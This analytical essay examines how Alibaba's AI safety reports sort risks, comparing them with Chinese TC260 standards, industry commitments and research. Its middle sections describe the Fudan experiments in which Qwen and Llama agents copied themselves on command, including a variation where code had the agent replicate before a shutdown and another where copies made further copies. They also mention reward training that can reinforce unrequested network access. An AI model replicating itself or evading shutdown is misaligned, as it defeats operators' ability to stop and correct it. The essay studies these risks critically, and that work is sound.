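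The authors evidently knew the research on severe risks, since they cite "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", a 2024 article in *Science* by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and others. The latest event mentioned in the draft is a United Nations resolution of July 2024, so Alibaba staff had probably written about loss of control months before the company's December report. If that report omits the subject, it is unlikely to be because Alibaba didn't know about it.

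Tsinghua AIIG and Alibaba propose that all parties build risk-management frameworks and track risks as people use AI. They also propose international channels for sharing warnings and coordinating in an emergency, and an expert panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments.

Most of this is work for governments and international bodies. The discussion of tools that companies have developed covers the same four types of risk as Deng does and gives no example of a company testing a model for signs of loss of control.

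One practical problem with this division of labour is that outsiders cannot test an unreleased model unless its developer lets them. Tsinghua AIIG and Alibaba themselves write that only people who develop and apply the technology first-hand can directly perceive its risks. An international panel would also be slow. Alibaba released Tongyi 2.5 in May 2024 and Qwen2 in June, so an annual report would often describe models that companies had already replaced.

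The draft also mentions that some leading experts have tried to draw red lines for AI, one of which is crossed when a system starts to deceive. Tsinghua AIIG and Alibaba respond that the types, scope and enforcement of such lines depend on further scientific progress.

Deception is hard to define. A model might write lines for a liar in a play, bluff in a game of poker, or hide a fault from the people testing it. All three involve false statements, but only hiding the fault would suggest that its operators were losing control. A developer could still test for that kind of deception before anyone agrees on a complete definition, but in the draft Alibaba does not commit to doing so.

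The draft's discussion of frontier capability names possible misusers but not the model abilities that would be dangerous in their hands, so a developer could not use it to design a test for those abilities.

### AI safety as a global public good

The University of Hong Kong profile of Fu Hongyu, Alibaba's head of research on AI governance, also credits him with a report called *AI Security as A Global Public Good*. A search found no copy of it. The English title could refer to attacks on AI or dangers from AI, because Chinese uses the same word (安全) for security and safety.

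Fu's report is easily confused with *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025), a similarly titled paper from Oxford that describes the safe development and use of AI as one of the most pressing problems of governance. Fu is not among its sixteen authors, so the paper is not evidence of Alibaba's views.

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can easily stop others from using. A published method for testing whether a model can copy itself would come close. Suppose the method costs 10 million yuan to develop and is worth 3 million to each of ten companies. It would be worth 30 million to them in total, but any company that paid for it alone would lose 7 million, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay.

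This reasoning supports sharing the cost of safety research. It could lead Alibaba to publish its own tests or ask governments to pay for them. The title of Fu's report is consistent with either approach.

### Self-replication in a Qwen model

In December 2024, the month of Alibaba's third report, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published a test of whether an Alibaba model could replicate itself. Self-replication matters for loss of control because switching off one computer does not stop a copy running on another.

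In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Meta's Llama 3.1-70B-Instruct. They connected each model to a program that let it run commands on a computer and read the results. At every turn, the program prompted the model to describe the situation, identify what was missing, plan three steps ahead and choose an action.

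The researchers then told the system to replicate itself on the same computer, and left it to work alone. A trial counted as a success if a separate, working copy of both the model and the program around it was running at the end. They ran ten trials with each model and restored the computer to its original state after each trial.

The Qwen system succeeded nine times and the Llama system five times, and neither ever refused. In three trials, the Llama system failed to work out what replication required, such as a separate running model for the copy.

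Ten trials are enough to show that the Qwen system could do the task, but they give only a rough success rate. At 95% confidence, the true rate under these conditions could be from about 56% to almost 100%. The difference between the two models is less certain. If they were equally capable, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 14% of the time. A model that refused a quarter of such requests would also have about a 6% chance of refusing none in ten trials.

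Pan and colleagues also tried two variations. In one, they added code that responded to a shutdown by telling the system to copy itself first. In the other, they asked the system to pass the instruction on to its copy, which would then make another. Both worked in at least some trials.

These results support a narrower conclusion than the paper's warning that AI systems could form a species and collude against humans. The systems copied themselves because the researchers told them to, so the study is evidence that they can do so, but not that they tend to do so unprompted. The shutdown variation also depended on the researchers' own code. Programs on Linux, the operating system they used, cannot intercept the shutdown signal they name, so some detail of their description is probably wrong.

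The conditions were easy too. The necessary files were in the system's starting folder, and the main experiments used a machine with eight powerful graphics processors, enough to run both the original and the copy. A system trying to escape from a company would have to find another suitable computer, gain access to it and avoid notice. Developers also install open models every day.

In one failed trial, the system shut down its own model while trying to clear a suspected conflict between programs. Pan and colleagues cite this as an example of how hard such systems are to control. It is a fair example, but it also counts against the idea that the system was trying to survive.

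The study still matters for Alibaba because anyone can download Qwen and give it the same instruction. Pan and colleagues chose models that can run locally because a copied agent that depends on a model on OpenAI's servers stops working if OpenAI turns the servers off. Alibaba cannot turn off downloaded copies of Qwen. The lack of refusals also suggests that Alibaba's safety training at the time did not cover requests to self-replicate.

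OpenAI and Google had reported the lowest level of self-replication risk for their models. Pan and colleagues mainly followed the two companies' method, but gave their systems more help with planning. Part of the difference in results may therefore come from the program surrounding the model. A developer who wants to find the limit of a model's abilities needs to test it with more than one such program before release, because users will also try different ones.

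*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), a second study from Fudan, extended the test to 32 AI systems and found that 11 could replicate themselves. This ability increased with the models' general capability. If this trend applies to Qwen, newer versions should be at least as good at the task as the September 2024 version. Alibaba would need tests other than self-replication to measure whether a model can help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack.

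### An agent trained to act

The Fudan systems followed an explicit instruction to copy themselves. Loss of control could also begin in training, if rewards teach an agent to do things nobody asked for.

*Let It Flow* (2025), by an Alibaba-linked group called the ROCK & ROLL & IFLOW & DT Joint Team, describes how the group trained such an agent, ROME. The group started with an Alibaba Qwen3 model and trained it further on more than a million records of actions and their results. In reinforcement learning, ROME acts, receives the result and continues until the task ends. Software then scores the whole attempt.

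Training on a single score for the whole attempt can reward unnecessary actions. In its simplest form, this training changes the parameters in proportion to R · Σ ∇ log p(aₜ | hₜ), where R is the score, aₜ is the action at step t, hₜ is everything before it, and ∇ log p(aₜ | hₜ) is the direction of parameter change that makes the action more likely. Suppose an agent repairs a program in 20 steps and, at step 12, opens a network connection it doesn't need. If the repair works and the score is positive, training pushes up the probability of all 20 actions, including opening the connection.

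Over many attempts, training should reinforce the useless action less than the useful ones, because it also occurs in failures. But if the action happens to help, perhaps by giving the agent access to the answer, training will strengthen it. The ROME group assigns credit to meaningful groups of actions instead of individual tokens. It presents this as a way to make long training more stable, not specifically as a safety measure.

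The group does have a control for agents that misbehave. Each task runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that contains any damage, and the software restricts each sandbox's network access. According to *Let It Flow*, the restrictions limit the effects of "misbehaving or compromised agents". Sandboxing fits the meaning of controllability as intervention much better than a qualification rate does. Deng's controls for the training stage cover only the data and tests of the model. The sandboxes also protect against ordinary crashes and damaged files, so their use does not show that the group expected to lose control of ROME.

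ROME itself reportedly behaved in unexpected ways during training. The paper's abstract and its description of the sandbox do not mention an incident, so anyone using these reports would first need to check them against its section on safety data. If the reports are accurate, they would be more direct evidence about loss of control than the Fudan trials, because nobody would have asked for the behaviour. It would also matter whether the operators noticed the behaviour and could stop it, since a sandbox that contained the agent would have worked as intended.

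### Whether a practice report may stop at present harms

A practice report describes what a company does, and Alibaba may have had little work on loss of control to describe. In 2023 it ran marketplaces with many sellers and a chatbot that users were already trying to mislead, so it could explain how it filtered data and reviewed answers. A chapter on losing control of a future system might have contained only speculation, and it could have drawn attention away from people losing money to fraud.

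In warning against early regulation, Tsinghua AIIG and Alibaba also argue that excitement about a new technology leads people to treat possible risks as if they had already arrived. They argue that development creates unknown risks and that only development can solve them, so they consider failing to develop the greatest risk.

The argument about development is too broad. Development includes better methods for inspecting and stopping AI systems, which would reduce the risk, but also more capable models, which could make it worse if those methods do not keep up. Waiting for progress in general does not ensure that the methods come first.

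The warning about early regulation is more persuasive, because a badly designed law can last for decades. But a company can test its own model without any new law. The Fudan team ran its main trials on a single machine within about three months of Qwen2.5's release. Alibaba could have described a similar test in a paragraph of the December 2024 report, even if the model had failed to replicate itself.

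Uncertainty about a danger is also a weak reason not to test for it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, the test would detect that ability half the time, and holding the model back would avoid a loss of 1 billion yuan. The test is worth up to 0.01 × 0.5 × 1 billion, or 5 million yuan. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the probability would have to be extremely small for a cheap test to be a waste of money.

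Open release strengthens the case for testing early, because Alibaba cannot recall downloaded copies. The decision to release the model belongs in a report on current practice because Alibaba makes it now, even though the harm may come later.

Leaving these risks out is easiest to justify in the 2022 white paper, whose known example is fraud by online sellers. It is harder to justify in the 2023 white paper, which Huanqiu presents as a systematic analysis of the main risks of large models, because readers could reasonably assume that any risk it omits is minor.

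By December 2024 the case was weaker still. Pan and colleagues cite self-replication evaluations that Google and OpenAI had published from April of that year, so other developers were already running such tests routinely. Alibaba could still have given most of its report to fraud, privacy and harmful content, but it had good reason to say whether it had tested its own models.

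## How the list compares with Chinese standards and other companies' reports

By December 2024, when Alibaba released its third report, Chinese standard-setters had already published warnings about losing control of AI and about AI that could help people make weapons. Alibaba Cloud had helped draft one of these documents, and Alibaba signed or contributed to several later ones, so the comparison is partly between different pieces of the company's own work.

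### Thirty-one risks and four types

TC260 released a preliminary draft of its *Basic Safety Requirements* in October 2023, two months before the 2023 white paper. The final text, published on 29 February 2024, became the basis of the national standard that the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued on 25 April 2025. CESI, Alibaba Cloud and Ant Group helped draft both the 2024 text and the national standard. SenseTime is listed as a drafter of only the 2024 text, and DeepSeek, whose open models compete with Qwen, of only the national standard.

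Both documents have an appendix with the same 31 risks in five groups. Most of the risks fit under one of Deng's four types.

| Group in the appendix | Risks | Closest of Deng's types |
|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "socialist core values" | 8 | Content security |
| Discriminatory content | 9 | Content security, with some overlap with model security |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Intellectual property for 2, no match for 3 |
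| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Personal information for 3, content security for 3, no match for 1 |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 | Content security for 1, no match for 1 |

Some of these placements are debatable. Deng treats recognisable faces as personal information, though using someone's likeness without permission could count as a content problem. The table puts defamation and harm to a person's health under content security because the harm comes from the model's output.

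On this count, 21 of the 31 risks concern content, three concern personal information and two concern intellectual property. Content risks would still be a majority if all the debatable ones were reclassified, because the first two groups in the 31-risk list contain 17 of them. Deng gives each type the same number of entries in the grids, so Alibaba's list looks more balanced than the list providers have to test against.

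The five risks without a match are breaches of business ethics, unfair competition through algorithms or data, answers too poor to help the user, and two catch-all entries. The competition entry matters for a company that owns marketplaces, because a shopping assistant that quietly favoured its owner's shops could fall under it but would fit awkwardly under any of Deng's types. Fraud has no entry of its own in the appendix either, although a fake review would count as false information.

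None of the 31 risks is a weakness of the model itself, because the appendix covers only what can be wrong with training data or output. The rules on attacks are in the main text, and in 2024 they covered injection attacks and attempts to overload a service. The 2025 standard adds monitoring for data theft and adversarial inputs, as well as regular checks for backdoors in the model, which a provider can remove by further training. All three threats were already on Deng's list in February 2024.

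Deng's four types resemble the headings of TC260's 2024 document much more than its list of risks. TC260 divides its section on training data content into illegal and unhealthy information, intellectual property, and personal information, and the next chapter covers model safety. These headings match Deng's types almost exactly, though TC260's chapter on the model mostly concerns the quality of its answers, while Deng's model security concerns weaknesses such as backdoors.

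### A warning about long-term risks, and its removal

The general provisions of TC260's 2024 document go well beyond the 31 risks. They tell providers to pay close attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that may be able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, and self-modify". Providers must also consider that people might use generative AI to write malicious software or create biological or chemical weapons. This passage, published ten months before Alibaba's third report, covers both loss of control and frontier capability risk.

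The warning is worded as a requirement, but a provider could hardly violate it. It is in chapter 4, and the safety assessment that providers submit to the authorities covers only chapters 5 to 8. TC260 does not include a test for self-replication, define how much help with a weapon would be too much, or specify what a provider should do if it finds such an ability. It is far more precise about banned keywords, recommending a list of at least 10,000 entries, updated weekly.

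The 2025 national standard omits the warning and the chapter of general provisions. Its requirements and appendices do not mention self-replication, deception by AI, or biological and chemical weapons. Some dangerous answers would still fail the content test, because the 31 risks include promotion of terrorism and anything else the law prohibits. But the test would not catch a model that could copy itself, because it examines only content, not actions.

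The drafters probably knew of the danger when they removed the warning. Two of them, Pan Xudong and Yang Min, are almost certainly the Fudan researchers of those names who helped write the self-replication study on a Qwen model.

The format of a national standard is a more likely reason. The 2025 text sets out how to evaluate each requirement, what result to expect and how to judge it. An assessor could not judge "pay close attention" this way. The 2025 text also omits a 2024 clause on the supply of chips and software. Both subjects appear in the governance framework that TC260 released between the two versions, so TC260 may have moved the concerns that are hard to test into general guidance. If so, the warning is no longer in the document that supports the registration of AI services, although the content rules are still there.

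### TC260's governance framework and its successor

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists 26 risks. Half come from the technology itself, such as biased training or hidden backdoors, and half from how people use it. They include all four of Deng's types. The framework also covers fraud more directly than Deng does, including phishing emails and realistic images or voices that get past face and voice recognition.

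The last entry is loss of control, which TC260 describes as a future in which AI might acquire outside resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. Unlike the definition in the Tsinghua–Alibaba draft, this one does not depend on technical defects. Self-awareness is a less useful part of the description because there is no agreed test for it, and a system could copy itself or resist shutdown without it.

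TC260 classes loss of control as an ethical risk, alongside discrimination and disruption of the social order, so it is covered by the two technical measures for ethical risks. One is to filter training data and check outputs for discrimination, which would not stop an agent from copying itself. The other is to equip systems in key sectors with emergency controls.

Elsewhere in the framework, TC260 advises developers to test models in simulated, closed-off environments and to be able to return a commercial product to an earlier version. It advises users in key sectors to keep AI under human authorisation and be ready to switch quickly to manual methods. It also wants systems to be registered if their computing and reasoning capacities pass a certain threshold, which it does not specify.

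The entry on weapons is more concrete. TC260 warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also warns of cyber weapons that find and exploit software flaws automatically. TC260 ties the danger to what a model can do, which the Tsinghua–Alibaba draft does not.

The framework's two main measures against this danger are for developers to exclude sensitive data about such weapons from training and for providers to trace what customers ultimately use their systems for. Only the first would still apply to downloaded copies of an open model like Qwen, and it would leave ordinary chemistry textbooks in the training data.

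TC260 released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. Alibaba and Huawei appear in its acknowledgments, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The new version has more on open models, jobs and catastrophic risks. It warns that terrorists could obtain knowledge of weapons through AI systems that retrieve documents. Excluding such documents from the training data is a weak defence, because the system can still retrieve them after training.

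Loss of control is also more prominent. A new appendix of principles begins by requiring that humans keep final decision-making authority, and the countermeasures include "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the change a "major leap" and said the core aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control (China Daily, 2025). A circuit breaker would work better for a model that Alibaba hosts than for a downloaded copy.

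Unlike Deng, TC260 now also grades risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a project that tracks Chinese standards for European organisations, describes five levels, from low to extremely serious. The grade depends on the setting, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of use. A more capable model could therefore get a higher grade than its predecessor in the same hospital, which could not happen under Alibaba's current rule.

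Neither version of the framework is binding, and Sheehan and Singer note that control of politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules. But they expect the guidance to become standards quickly. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading. Alibaba may therefore have to grade its systems under rules based on the framework.

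### The safety commitments of December 2024

Alibaba signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) in the same month that it released its third report. The commitments come from the China AI Industry Alliance, an industry body founded in 2017, and have 17 first signatories, including Ant Group, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, SenseTime, Tencent and Volcano Engine (ByteDance's cloud business).

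Each signatory promises to:

- name a leader responsible for safety, set up a specialised team and define "realistic" baselines for risk;
- have specialists test models by trying to make them fail before every release or update;
- protect training data, business secrets and users' privacy;
- secure the software and hardware that run its AI systems;
- publish information about what its models can do, their limits and their risks;
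- carry out research on the safety of new applications and share the findings.

Loss of control comes up only in the last of these. The companies promise to assess "uncontrollable elements" in agents and in robots or other machines that run on AI. The phrase appears with bias and discrimination in a list of possible research subjects, so a company could keep the promise by publishing research only on bias in robots. The text does not mention self-replication or deception.

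Frontier capability risk is missing. For large models, the signatories prioritize testing general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. Better reasoning can also make a model more useful to an attacker, but the companies do not promise to check for that.

The promise to define baselines could still give Alibaba a reason to delay a release, for example if it decided that a model able to copy itself on command fell below its baseline. But each company chooses its own baselines, and the commitments do not require it to publish them or to stop when a model falls below one. They also set no penalty for breaking a promise. Enforcement comes mainly from public criticism, which depends on how much the companies disclose.

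### The guideline of May 2026

TC260 released its *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* on 19 May 2026. Alibaba Group, CESI, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tsinghua University were among the drafters, according to the China Daily report *Guideline calls for human-centric AI* (Jiang and Shi, 2026). The guidelines are a "principle-based and reference technical document", so they advise Alibaba without binding it.

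The guideline calls for humans to stay in charge of AI, and for ways to control a system, intervene in it and respond to emergencies at key stages. Control here means the ability to intervene, as it did for Alibaba Cloud and CAICT in 2024.

But the guideline is mostly about people voluntarily handing over too much to AI. It warns against excessively replacing human decisions with AI and advises users not to let AI replace real relationships. *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (Mok, 2026) summarizes one of its messages as avoiding blind reliance on AI. A bank that let AI assess its loans could lose control this way, even if the system never resisted human control, because after a few years no employee would know how to assess a loan.

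A company could formally meet the guideline by keeping a person in the process without giving that person real control. Suppose an agent proposes 600 stock orders a day and a manager has to approve each one. In an eight-hour day, the manager has at most 48 seconds per order. Most orders will be fine, so the manager will probably start approving them without reading them.

Fan Kefeng, a vice-president of CESI, said the guideline was needed because agents make AI applications more autonomous. By 2026 CESI and Alibaba were helping to write about human intervention, but this is weaker evidence of Alibaba's own practice than a test result would be.

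### Alibaba beside other companies and CAICT

Alibaba, Ant Group, SenseTime and Volcano Engine all signed the Alliance's commitments, which allows a limited comparison between them. The commitments show what the companies were willing to promise together, but not how each one sorts risks in its own reports.

| Subject | Deng's slides, February 2024 | TC260's requirements, February 2024 | TC260's framework, September 2024 | The four companies' joint commitments, December 2024 | National standard, April 2025 |
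|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | One of four types | Most of the 31 risks | Included | Only bias and discrimination, as research subjects | Most of the 31 risks |
| Privacy | One of four types | Included | Included | Encryption and limits on access | Included |
| Intellectual property | One of four types | Included | Included | Only business secrets | Included |
| Fraud | Not named | Not named | Phishing and false identities | Not named | Not named |
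| Loss of control | Absent | A general warning | A future ethical risk | A research subject | Absent |
| Frontier capability | Absent | A general warning | Weapons and cyberattacks | Absent | Absent |

The commitments do not mention illegal content, the largest subject in the standard, even though all the signatories that offer chatbots in China have to control it. They may omit it because the law already requires this control, so a voluntary promise would add nothing. Another possible reason is that the Alliance was writing partly for foreign readers, since its text refers to earning the trust of the global community. The omission does not mean that the companies ignore illegal content.

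Alibaba or Alibaba Cloud helped to write both CAICT's 2024 report on large-model safety and the December 2023 study by SenseTime and CAICT, so neither is an independent comparison.

CAICT also publishes reports without Alibaba as a named co-author. In its December 2024 risk governance report, CAICT observes that thinking about AI risk has become more global, systematic and forward-looking. Its January 2026 report on safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, adds that protection against AI risks is still at an exploratory stage and that testing has become harder, and proposes a general framework for action by industry. Like Alibaba, CAICT was writing for companies that need guidance they can apply.

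### Why Alibaba's list looks as it does

Regulatory compliance best explains the four types. They closely match the headings of TC260's requirements, which Alibaba had to meet to offer its models to the public. Tsinghua AIIG and Alibaba describe registration with the authorities as the main way companies implement the rules on training data, models and services. Companies had registered 117 models by April 2024.

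Compliance would also explain the gaps if Alibaba concentrated on what assessors check. TC260's warning about self-replication and weapons was not part of the assessment, and Deng's slides do not include these risks. This evidence is slightly weaker because TC260 published the final text on the last day of the month in which Deng spoke, so the warning may not have been public yet, although Alibaba Cloud had helped draft the document.

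Two features of the slides do not fit this explanation well. Deng leaves out political content, which is central to the Chinese rules, perhaps because the audience was international. Deng also includes ownership of generated work. TC260 did not require providers to settle who owns it, but ownership matters commercially to a company whose customers want to sell what they make.

Deng's four types of risk don't include fraud, although people with a background in platform security, who had spent years catching dishonest sellers, would be expected to put it near the top, as Alibaba apparently did in 2022. The controls fit that background much better, since marketplaces routinely manage accounts, inspect content during use and trace whoever spread it.

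There is also little evidence about who wrote the white papers. Xue Hui worked in security and Deng on standards, but neither is known to have written them.

The same four types could appear because of the conventions of such reports, without direct influence from regulation. The Tsinghua–Alibaba draft treats these types as the industry's usual headings for governance tools, but Alibaba had reason to present its own approach as normal.

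The lists also vary with the kind of document. The same draft says the AI principles of Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Tencent and SenseTime share a different list: benefit to society, safety and controllability, privacy, fairness, and transparency. Alibaba used one list for its principles, another for its tools and a third when it signed the commitments. A report on practice would naturally follow the list for tools, which has no heading for control over the system.

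By 2025, loss of control had become an ordinary subject for a Chinese report on AI ethics. *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* (China Center for Information Industry Development, 2025) lists it as one of five ethical risks, along with infringement of rights, discrimination, harm to society and unclear responsibility. The center, like CESI, belongs to the industry ministry. A report could therefore include loss of control without risking official disapproval, at least after TC260's framework did so in September 2024. The 2023 white paper did not have that precedent.

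The lack of a standard definition may also have played a part. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's centre for security and strategy (CISS), finds no established definition of AI loss of control in Chinese writing. The Tsinghua–Alibaba draft had offered one a year earlier, so this can only mean that none had become standard. A company could still have described the problem in plain words, as TC260 did when it wrote about AI that copies itself.

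The comparison supports compliance over platform security as an explanation for the four types, but it does not show whether compliance explains them better than convention does. Similar headings are likely under either explanation because some of the same organisations worked on both the rules and the reports. CESI led the drafting of the standard and co-published the white papers, while Ant Group, Baidu and SenseTime helped to write both the 2024 requirements and the SenseTime–CAICT report.

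Other companies' lists would better test whether Alibaba's platform background shaped its own. Ant Group runs a payment service and faces fraud every day, while SenseTime began in image recognition. If both independently used the same four types as Alibaba, the platform background would explain very little. If Ant gave fraud its own heading and SenseTime did not, a company's business would seem to influence which risks it lists.

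Alibaba's December 2024 report could help show whether the company's choice of risks followed regulation or convention. By then TC260's framework had made loss of control and weapons acceptable subjects for a report, but providers still did not have to test for them. If the report discussed these wider risks, Alibaba was more probably following what Chinese institutions had begun to write about, whereas keeping to the four types would suggest that it was following the testing requirements.
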